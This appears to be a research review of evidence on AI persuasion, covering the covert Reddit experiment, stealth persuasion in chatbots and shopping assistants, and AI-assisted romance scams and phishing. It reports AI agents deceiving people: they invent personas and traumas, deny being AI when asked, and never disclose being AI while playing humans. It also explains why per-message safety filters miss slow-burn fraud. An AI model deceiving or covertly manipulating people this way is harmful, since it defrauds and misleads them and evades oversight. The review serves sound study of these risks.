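*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Models and humans differed in persuasiveness by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

Results varied widely between the studies, and their designs explain much of why AI showed no lead on average. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. Seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation, and in five of those the message had fewer than 200 words. When a person and a model each write one short text, the model can't benefit from writing more or replying faster. Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for topic and model and found that models did better in conversations,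 but 12 comparisons are too few for an analysis with that many factors.

The debates with GPT-4 also kept the model's messages short. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human rivals wrote more than it did. GPT-4 without personal details did about as well as a person, which is what we would expect if AI's lead comes from the amount it writes. But GPT-4 is also a much weaker model than those in the 2026 contest, so the result doesn't establish length as the cause.

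An experiment with fewer constraints on the model found a clearer lead over humans. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten two-choice questions while a persuader argued for one of the answers, sometimes the wrong one. Participants earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for winning them over. Participants chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat and the humans 14. The results also varied by model. DeepSeek v3 wrote 51 words per chat and had no significant lead overall, although it was better than humans at misleading people.

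Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won partly because it sounded certain, using words such as "completely" and "totally". Such words can't fully explain why AI systems win, because the systems in the 2026 contest used fewer of them than the humans did and still beat them.

Claude's lead also faded, starting at about 13 points on the first question and shrinking by roughly a point with each later one, mostly because people stopped following it towards wrong answers. After participants had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders showed no such drop. People apparently learn to discount an AI that they have caught being wrong, which is a problem for any agent that has to keep a conversation going. It is less of a problem for Elena than for a quiz partner, because Martin has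 no answer of his own to compare with her account of the flower trade.

### Actions, stakes and paid attention

The test that slowed the AI down measured opinions, and getting people to act may work differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. With only 15 approaches in the first experiment and eight in the second, a moderate link could have gone undetected, but the findings on information are clearer evidence of a difference. In the first experiment, how much people felt they had learned correlated at 0.87 with opinion change and −0.15 with signing. In the second, the instruction to argue from facts about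 the issue was the least effective of the eight at getting signatures, though it still added 16 points, compared with 24 for a prompt that combined all the others.

If action depends less on information than opinion does, an agent limited to short messages may lose less persuasive power when it seeks a signature or a payment than when it is trying to change someone's mind. The donation experiment didn't test this because it didn't include the restricted AI. In the petition experiments, opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This suggests that such an agent would do best to contact existing supporters when it seeks signatures and other people when it seeks to change opinions.

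The actions in these experiments were small. Signing a petition takes a name and an email address, and the donations came out of a bonus that participants had just received. Nobody had to risk their own savings, so we can't tell from the results how likely Martin is to hand over his savings.

The participants had also agreed to talk and were paid for it, at about £12 an hour in the 2026 contest, whereas someone who gets an unexpected text can ignore it. Suppose a disguised agent moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only one in 20 of those it contacts has a conversation with it. Its average effect on everyone it contacts, called the intention-to-treat effect, is then 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 points. Even people who use a chatbot every day may never raise the subject it is meant to argue about. This helps explain why Velez and colleagues measured an effect of only 0.034 standard deviations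 after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

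## Does hidden persuasion work outside survey experiments?

Hidden persuasion can work outside survey experiments, but it seems to work well only when people are already discussing the subject the agent argues about or choosing among the kind of products it promotes. Most of the evidence comes from three projects. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a debating forum, Velez and colleagues hid political arguments in a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, and a team at Princeton had shopping assistants promote particular books. People on the forum didn't know that a machine was writing to them, while people in the other two projects knew they were using one but didn't know what it was designed to get them to think or choose.

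### Secret accounts on a debating forum

The forum, r/changemyview, is on the discussion site Reddit and has nearly four million members. Members post opinions and invite others to challenge those views. Every direct reply must dispute some part of the opinion, and posters who change their minds, even partly, award the reply a mark called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers replied to posts there with comments written by language models, without telling anyone on the forum.

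*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft, describes the researchers' method. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models saw only the post. For a personalized reply, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on comments that had won deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay centred on 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted.

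The team started with 34 accounts. Ho reported in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning they could still see the forum but other members couldn't see their posts. The remaining 13 kept posting about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets around 7,000.

Many of the accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, published by The Decoder, reports that one account claimed to have been a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, and another claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault. Others posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans. The researchers' instructions allowed this. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*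 quotes a prompt that ruled out lying about "facts and real events" but let the model make up a persona and share its past experiences. This distinction didn't protect readers, who would take the persona's experiences as facts and real events. For example, one account supported its view of immigration with the history of its Hispanic wife's family, including who had immigrated legally and who had received an amnesty in 1993.

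After the experiment became public, the moderators released an archive of 1,532 comments, with a median length of 226 words. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify them. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma. About three-quarters cited outside sources and 65% appealed to personal experience, but only 4% claimed formal credentials. The paper also reports that 67% of comments either claimed an identity or referred to the identity of the person addressed. The 43% is the better measure of how often the accounts pretended to be someone, because the broader count is loose: its examples include general mentions of teenagers and American tourists.

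### How the experiment came out

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after collecting the data. On 26 April the moderators announced it to the forum, listed the accounts it used and called it "unauthorized". Forum rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They filed a complaint with the university and asked for an apology and a promise not to publish.

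The researchers replied that they needed people who were unaware of the experiment, because volunteers who know someone may be trying to persuade them don't behave like the targets of a real manipulator. This concern about method has some merit and applies to most of the experiments in the previous section, but whether it justifies skipping consent is a separate question. It is a weaker defense of some details of the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* includes the prompt for the model that profiled posters, in which the researchers told the model that these users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, though none had.

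Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. It also said it would do more to verify that its users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in advance and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice isn't binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher. It also told the moderators that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment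 using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The university's position shifted within days. By the end of April, the researchers had decided not to publish, and the committee planned stricter reviews and prior coordination with online communities. The researchers later apologised.

In a Bluesky post reported by Retraction Watch, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, said the experiment had harmed the forum itself. She worried that members would stop trusting that they were arguing with people, and that the forum couldn't function without that trust.

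### What 137 deltas can show

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. That is a rate of 7.7%. The researchers reported higher rates in their draft because they counted only some of the posts.

| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Trained on the forum's style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
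| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

By these figures, the personalized replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. The team withdrew the work, so no journal has peer-reviewed the figures, and they warrant more caution than the headlines suggested.

The researchers randomized which kind of AI reply a post received, so the first three rows can be compared fairly. Profiling the posters made no detectable difference, which fits the very small benefit from personalization in the British experiments. Training on the forum's style seems to have made the replies worse. The comparison with humans in the fourth row is weaker because posts weren't randomly assigned to humans or AI. People choose which posts to answer, and many presumably write only a line or two, while each AI reply was the best of 16 and ran to a couple of hundred words. The researchers did adjust for how quickly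 replies arrived, and they compared the AI with experienced members who had already earned many deltas. The personalized replies still ranked in the 98th percentile among those members, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to low-effort human comments.

Deleted posts are a bigger problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that later disappeared, leaving 478. If people who had no interest in changing their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters would be unusually persuadable. If the three groups were about the same size, the average rate was roughly (18.0 + 16.8 + 9.0) ÷ 3 = 14.6%, or about 70 deltas on 478 posts. Even if none of the 583 missing posts would have produced a delta, the rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061 = 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure. So the AI probably did earn deltas at a higher rate than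 humans, though perhaps not at "three to six times" the human rate. Even this is uncertain, because the researchers didn't report whether they had dropped deleted posts from the human baseline too.

Willison raises a different objection, which a recount could not settle. The models were free to invent experiences, whereas most human commenters presumably stick to their own. The experiment may therefore have measured the advantage of making things up, and a human liar might have done just as well. That would seriously weaken the claim that machines are more persuasive than people, but it hardly matters to someone worried about Elena, because a fraudster's agent will lie too.

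Alpert and Adams (2025) point out in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the team had no way of excluding other bots, so language models rather than people may have awarded some of the deltas.

A delta also shows only that a poster reported some change of view, however small, and nobody asked the posters a month later whether the change had lasted. The posters had also come to the forum to hear counterarguments. People there openly try to persuade each other, so apart from the research itself, the accounts mainly concealed their identity. They are more like Dana, the campaign volunteer who is really a language model, than Elena, who conceals both her identity and her purpose.

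The experiment is better evidence that AI-written comments can go unnoticed. The researchers wrote that over four months no member raised the suspicion that AI had written their comments, although the forum attracts people who enjoy finding flaws in arguments. Most of the researchers' accounts lasted less than two weeks, but the shadow bans apparently did not result from readers recognising the writing as AI-generated.

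### Eight weeks of passing remarks

On r/changemyview, the poster had already chosen the topic and asked for an argument. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a persuader has to wait for its topic to come up. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, such as web search and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip.

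The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In the stealth group, 1,422 people used the assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

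The hidden instructions allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if it fitted. For example, if someone asked about jobs at risk from automation, the assistant might explain basic income in passing and give a reason to like it. A second model checked whether each remark seemed natural, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Participants knew throughout that they were using an AI, but they didn't know its purpose.

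Opportunities for hidden persuasion were scarce. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it is easy to bring up, and they expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it. After five weeks only a third had, so they put an economics story at the top of every user's daily news digest and added suggested questions about money to the home page. By the end, 60% had been in at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, and it came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. An operator would have far fewer opportunities to change opinions about abortion this way. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

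The stealth group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The researchers detected no change in any of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks. The one open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On the question that the researchers treated as a hypothetical vote, the stealth group moved by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

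An obvious explanation is that 40% of people never encountered the topic. If the hidden instructions had no effect on them, the average effect on everyone else was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. The researchers also did a stricter calculation that counted people as reached only if they had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The instructions raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations per person reached.

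Both figures are far below 0.36. If reach were the only difference, eight weeks of hidden persuasion should have moved the group by 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.22 standard deviations, more than six times the observed shift. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the remarks having less effect on the people who saw them.

The passing remarks were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The open conversation also had the advantage of timing, since participants answered the questions straight after it, while a passing remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This is only a rough guide, because those people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about.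 The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

A pilot test on the same platform suggests that persuasion with a hidden purpose can work when people are discussing the relevant subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the others, it had instructions to be balanced. The secret argument shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it had shrunk to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. These results aren't exactly comparable with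 those for basic income, because the topic was different and the comparison was with a balanced chat.

Some users noticed something even though the persuasion was mild. On a five-point scale, the stealth group agreed more strongly than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points, and that it felt biased, by 0.12. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they had sent about as many messages as the control group. Their consent form had mentioned that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary customers. The open conversation was much more noticeable, scoring 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on trying to persuade, compared with 0.13 for the stealth assistant. An AI company could push harder than Velez and colleagues did, but its persuasion would then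 be less well hidden.

A company could also use methods the researchers didn't try, such as training a model to slant its answers instead of adding an instruction, or slanting the sources it searches. An effect too small to notice in one person could still matter, since a one-point shift could decide a close election. The confidence interval for the effect on votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which is too wide to show whether a shift that large would happen.

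Elena's task is easier in one respect because she doesn't have to wait for Martin to bring up cryptocurrency. She can tell him about her uncle whenever she likes, but raising the subject too early or too often would give her away.

### Selling a book without seeming to

People who ask a shopping assistant for a recommendation give it an opportunity to persuade them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of eBooks browsed a real Kindle catalogue and chose one book to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, and the researchers varied how hard the chatbot pushed the sponsored books.

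| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

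Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting those books first made little difference, even in a chat, so people's choices changed because of what the chatbot said about the books. The five models were about equally persuasive.

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was told to persuade, and 15% when it was also told to hide this. People who did notice were usually right about which books it was pushing. Participants in the last row had received a warning and could see the labels, yet they scored only 35%, which suggests that the measure misses some awareness. Some of them probably knew the books were sponsored but didn't think of that as bias.

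Hiding the persuasion weakened it here too. Compared with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, open persuasion raised the share of shoppers choosing those books by 34 percentage points and hidden persuasion raised it by 14, about 40% as much. That is still a lot of influence for a seller to have over customers who mostly don't realise it is there. Passing remarks about basic income retained far less of the effect of open persuasion, presumably because a book shopper wants to hear about books and has to choose one.

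The stakes were also very low. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, and between 61% and 70% did, with no clear difference between the groups. Most of them therefore valued the book at less than a dollar, and it can't take much to sway someone's choice between two such books. When the researchers revealed which titles had been sponsored and offered the swap again, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the three persuasion groups kept their book. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. It would be harder for an assistant to sell a worse or more expensive product, and the experiments don't show how much harder.

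### Whether anyone writes back

In all three projects, the people who might be influenced had started the conversation. The Reddit poster had asked for counterarguments, the chatbot user had a question and the shopper wanted a book, whereas Martin was only being polite about a stranger's dog. None of these studies measured how often people answer a chat started by a stranger, or how long they continue it. For unsolicited contact, these figures may matter more than anything else in the calculation.

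Suppose an agent texts 100,000 people and has an effect of 10 percentage points on those who stay until it makes its case. If 1% reply and a tenth of them stay, that leaves 100 people, and the average effect across everyone it texted is 0.01 points. If 20% reply and half of them stay, that leaves 10,000 people, and the average effect is 1 point. Both sets of rates are hypothetical, but these studies don't rule out either. The average effect differs a hundredfold between the two cases, while the most persuasive of the recent models that Chen and colleagues tested was less than twice as persuasive as the least.

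The closest available figure for how often people reply to a stranger's message comes from study recruitment. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to invite them to join their study, and 7,099 of them, about one in 700, began the first survey. This is a poor substitute for a real reply rate because signing up for months of surveys takes far more effort than telling someone they have the wrong number, and some of the emails probably went to spam.

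The people who reply may also be lonelier or more trusting than paid volunteers, so the agent could persuade them more than the experiments suggest. Or they might be bored people knowingly wasting a scammer's time. How much this matters depends on the operator's goal. A political campaign would gain almost nothing from 100 conversations, but a fraudster might need only one of them to end in a bank transfer.

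## Can a chat agent win enough trust to defraud someone?

A chat agent can win a good deal of trust in a week of texting. In the frauds that investigators have described, though, people still do much of the chatting and take over to collect the money. Most of the evidence comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds and five victims between 2022 and 2025. They then tested on volunteers whether an AI agent could do the trust-building.

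### From a wrong number to a fake trading site

The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 people with more senior jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. Gressel and colleagues used the insiders' accounts to divide romance-baiting into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker.

In the hook stage, workers send "wrong number" texts in bulk or approach people from dating profiles, often set up with bought identity documents. One trafficked worker said that they had to learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts, and move the promising ones to an encrypted app, where the original platform can't see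 what happens next. When Elena asks Martin whether he has a dog, he takes it as small talk, but a worker in a compound would ask it to collect information about him.

The line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker writes every day, flatters the target, invents past hardships that match the target's own and lets slip signs of wealth. Some messages are small orders that sound like kindness, such as telling the target to put the phone down and eat properly. The researchers think these build a habit of obeying. The worker brings up money slowly. One victim refused to invest for a long time and told the scammer it was risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution, apologised for any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's account instead. He then began to describe the life they would have together, and the victim gradually gave in.

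The sinker stage begins when the worker hands the chat account to a senior specialist. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described this system. The name on the screen stays the same, so the victim doesn't know that someone else is writing. The specialist brings the victim onto a fake trading site, where the balance rises and small withdrawals often work. Invented fees, frozen accounts or "system errors" block larger withdrawals until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

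Victims can still trust the scammer well into this stage. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, investigators notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them did not know it was a scam. The FBI referred 38 of the victims to a specialist for suicide intervention.

Most of the work comes before the theft. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the hook and line stages. The other 13% were managers, who handled the extraction, money laundering and technical systems. Gressel and colleagues present the 87% as the share of scam labour that is scripted conversation and would be easy to automate. The estimate describes only one division, and other compounds may organise their work differently.

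### Why the compounds still used people

From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate, to rewrite rough drafts in a particular tone and to write replies to victims' messages that they pasted in. One worker spoke no English and relied on it completely. Three former forced labourers described much the same routine in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

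Video calls were also routine. Workers could take a short "verification" call on a laptop that swapped their faces, and one all-male team used this to run a single persona for several victims at once. A brief video call is therefore weak evidence that Elena looks like her photographs, or even that only one person is playing her.

Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described attempts to automate the conversation itself. In some of these, bots sent the greetings and human workers took over when a target replied. In others, one worker used a model to draft replies to several victims at once. None of the insiders reported an AI agent that ran the whole line stage, let alone the whole fraud.

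Insiders said that the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was cheaper than paying a developer for each message a model wrote. The study gives no prices, so this is hard to check, but it is plausible. A compound already has workers who each handle dozens of conversations, and it recovers part of their cost by fining them and charging them for amenities. Some families also pay for a relative's release, in one case $40,000. Gressel and colleagues expect agents to become cheaper than this labour as model prices fall and police raids make compounds riskier to run. Their interviews ended in 2025, so the comparison may already be out of date.

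Cheaper conversation would also make poorer people worth defrauding. Suppose a two-month conversation costs the operator $40 in labour and one target in 100 pays. That victim must lose at least $4,000 (100 × $40) for the operator to break even. If software cuts the cost to $2 per conversation, the break-even loss falls to $200. These figures are invented, but they show why automation may most endanger the people scam compounds now drop for having too little money.

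The researchers expect people to keep handling the sinker stage themselves for longer. The stage is short and involves improvising when a victim resists, and one mistake can waste weeks of work, so syndicates give it only to their most skilled staff.

### A week on WhatsApp

To test the line stage, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from the first author's university and related networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days, and believed both were people. One was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in support. It remembered conversations from earlier days, waited a few minutes before answering, stayed offline overnight and got back in touch after a long silence. The human and AI partners followed similar plans based on scam playbooks,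 but left out the romance.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake trading site. The volunteers then rated both partners on several trust questionnaires. The table gives the average rating gap in favour of the AI, divided by the standard deviation of the individual gaps.

| Questionnaire | Gap in favour of the AI | P value |
|---|---|---|
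| Emotional trust | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust in online contact | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.007 |

If the gaps in trust follow a normal distribution, an overall figure of 0.64 means that about 16 of the 22 people who finished trusted the AI more than the human. The AI's advantage was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in a partner, and less certain for reliability, such as expecting the partner to keep a promise.

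The AI persuaded 46% of participants to comply with the app request and the human partners 18%, or about 10 people against 4. The paper calls this difference significant but reports no test for it, as it does for the trust scores. Both partners asked the same 22 people, so the comparison depends on those who complied with only one of them. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human, which gives a P value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03. If one of those four turned the AI down, the P value rises to 0.07, and if all four did, it is 0.18. Without the individual answers, we can't tell whether the P value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

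Even a real difference might not be due to trust, because the two partners recommended different apps and used different pretexts. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool. Some people would install a productivity tool but not a game, whoever asked.

The human partners were also a weak benchmark. They were university employees with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal duties. A worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and faces punishment for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their result shows that an agent can outdo briefly trained university employees, but it doesn't establish that an agent can outdo a professional swindler.

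Participants typically sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI. (The paper also describes this as nearly twice as many as they sent to the human, but 70% would already be 2.3 times as many.) One person called the AI's company "almost addictive", and another praised it as a good listener. It is hard to say how much of this came from what the agent wrote and how much from its constant availability. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, because software can supply constant attention cheaply.

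Other features of the study probably made trust easier to win than it would be for Elena. A university had introduced the partners and said they were people. Volunteers who installed an app at a partner's request had no savings at stake and could reasonably assume that the university wouldn't allow anything harmful. Participants also received a small payment for completing seven days of contact, so the study can't show how many would have stopped replying without the payment. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled still dropped out. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest rather than to harm, but a scammer fails when a target loses interest, and the final scores exclude the people who dropped out.

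On the other hand, the participants were probably more comfortable with technology than many fraud victims, and the agent had only a week. The models it used are also much less capable than those available at the end of 2026. The study is too small to quantify the AI's advantage, but it shows that an agent could keep up a false identity for days with people who came to like it.

### Obvious once someone asks

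After the week ended, the researchers told participants that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 identified it correctly. Some had wondered earlier, usually because their partner seemed to know too much, but nearly all of them had dismissed the idea. One participant had asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer. The partner said he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. When the agent forgot a name or introduced itself twice, it said it had a bad memory, and the conversation continued.

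Gressel and colleagues attribute the later success to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. That could explain people's confidence but not their accuracy. With no useful clues, about 11 of the 22 would have guessed correctly, and the chance of 20 or more doing so is less than one in 10,000. The chats must have contained clues that people noticed and explained away. The debriefing may have given them another clue, because its description of the AI as "designed to build trust" pointed towards the friendlier partner.

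This is a better result for humans than the short Turing tests would suggest, although participants, like the interrogators in those tests, knew by then that one partner was a machine. Martin has had no such hint, but rereading the three weeks of messages and considering whether she is a machine might still help him, ideally before she mentions her uncle's trading tips again.

### Getting the first click

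The WhatsApp study did not test the hook stage, because participants had agreed to chat every day. A test of AI-written phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal information, comes a little closer. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters journalists to send 268 such emails to 108 older volunteers in California, with each person receiving one to three. The emails offered things like discounts or news of a charity for the elderly, and a click led to a page explaining the study.

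Twelve people (11%) clicked, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 18%. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on an offer of grocery savings and couldn't explain why, since he didn't need a discount. He had nearly lost $200 in a real phishing scam the previous Christmas.

The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the emails more effective. The 11% is a share of people, some of whom had three chances to click, so it can't be compared directly with the 5.8% that Reuters mentions, which is the share of test emails that succeeded when companies sent them to their own staff through the security firm Proofpoint. Counted per email, the older volunteers clicked on 12 of 268, or 4.5%. The volunteers and the company staff differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but nothing in these figures suggests that the AI's emails were unusually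 good. An earlier experiment led by Heiding compared AI and human emails directly and found that university students clicked on ChatGPT's phishing emails about as often as on human-written ones.

The journalists chose the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, as a criminal might, which would raise the click rate. But the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Clicking is a much smaller step than replying, which is itself a much smaller step than transferring savings. For a fraudster, AI's main advantage at this stage is probably that it can write thousands of different messages in any language at almost no cost.

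### Why filters miss a friendly chat

Developers offer filters that scan what a model reads and writes for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of the hook and line stages. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% of the conversations, Google's Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's moderation tool 18.8%. All of these flags were false alarms. For example, OpenAI's tool classed a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did much better with cruder frauds, flagging 98% of tax scams and 76% of scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid. The OpenAI and Google tools, which mainly look for abusive language, flagged none of these cruder scams.

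Each filter checked one message at a time, and in romance-baiting almost every message is harmless when read alone. "Did you sleep well?" is part of a fraud only because of what the sender plans to do in a month. The test was hard because GPT-4.1 had written the conversations and they ended before anyone asked for money. But a developer may only ever see the friendly messages if an agent sends them for weeks and a person then takes over.

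The researchers suggest that filters should follow whole conversations and look for sudden intimacy followed by a turn to investments. That would help when one system handles both parts. It would help less against an operation that moves the victim to another app before mentioning money. The filters would also have to avoid flagging real couples who discuss their savings. Developers cannot rely on models to disclose that they are AI, since GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 never did so in 300 attempts while playing a human persona.

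### The networks that developers have caught

AI developers have nevertheless found scam networks among their customers, partly because scammers use chatbots for much more than romantic messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a group of accounts that probably operated around Poipet in Cambodia. Staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for fake dating profiles, then used those relationships to promote bogus investments in cryptocurrency and gold. They also forged passports and legal notices, and kept records of workers' debts, fines and loan repayments. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. Judging by their own messages, the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets.

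People in Poipet appear to have used the model mainly as a translator and ghostwriter. A second Cambodian network came closer to using it as an agent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) calls this operation "Date Bait". It advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men on social media. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT alternated with automated replies to keep him interested. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, which led to a final large demand that the scammers called the "kill".

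The division of labour resembles the one the insiders described, except that software now handles the early conversation while people still complete the fraud. But these men had clicked on an advertisement, so the operation doesn't show that a bot can win over someone who never sought company. Based on what the scammers typed into its products, OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, though it couldn't confirm their claims to be making thousands of dollars a day. It also thinks carefully targeted advertising did much to attract the victims.

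"Date Bait" was unusual, as OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) found that most of the networks the company had banned were adding AI to old methods, mainly to translate and write messages. One of them invited people to WhatsApp groups in which about half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their profits. The scammers wrote every investor's part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

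Anthropic (2025) reported on a romance scam bot powered by several AI models. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot ran on Telegram, had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Anthropic's model Claude for its emotional intelligence. One user uploaded a picture of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the period up to August 2026, still listed scams and fraud among its seven areas of misuse.

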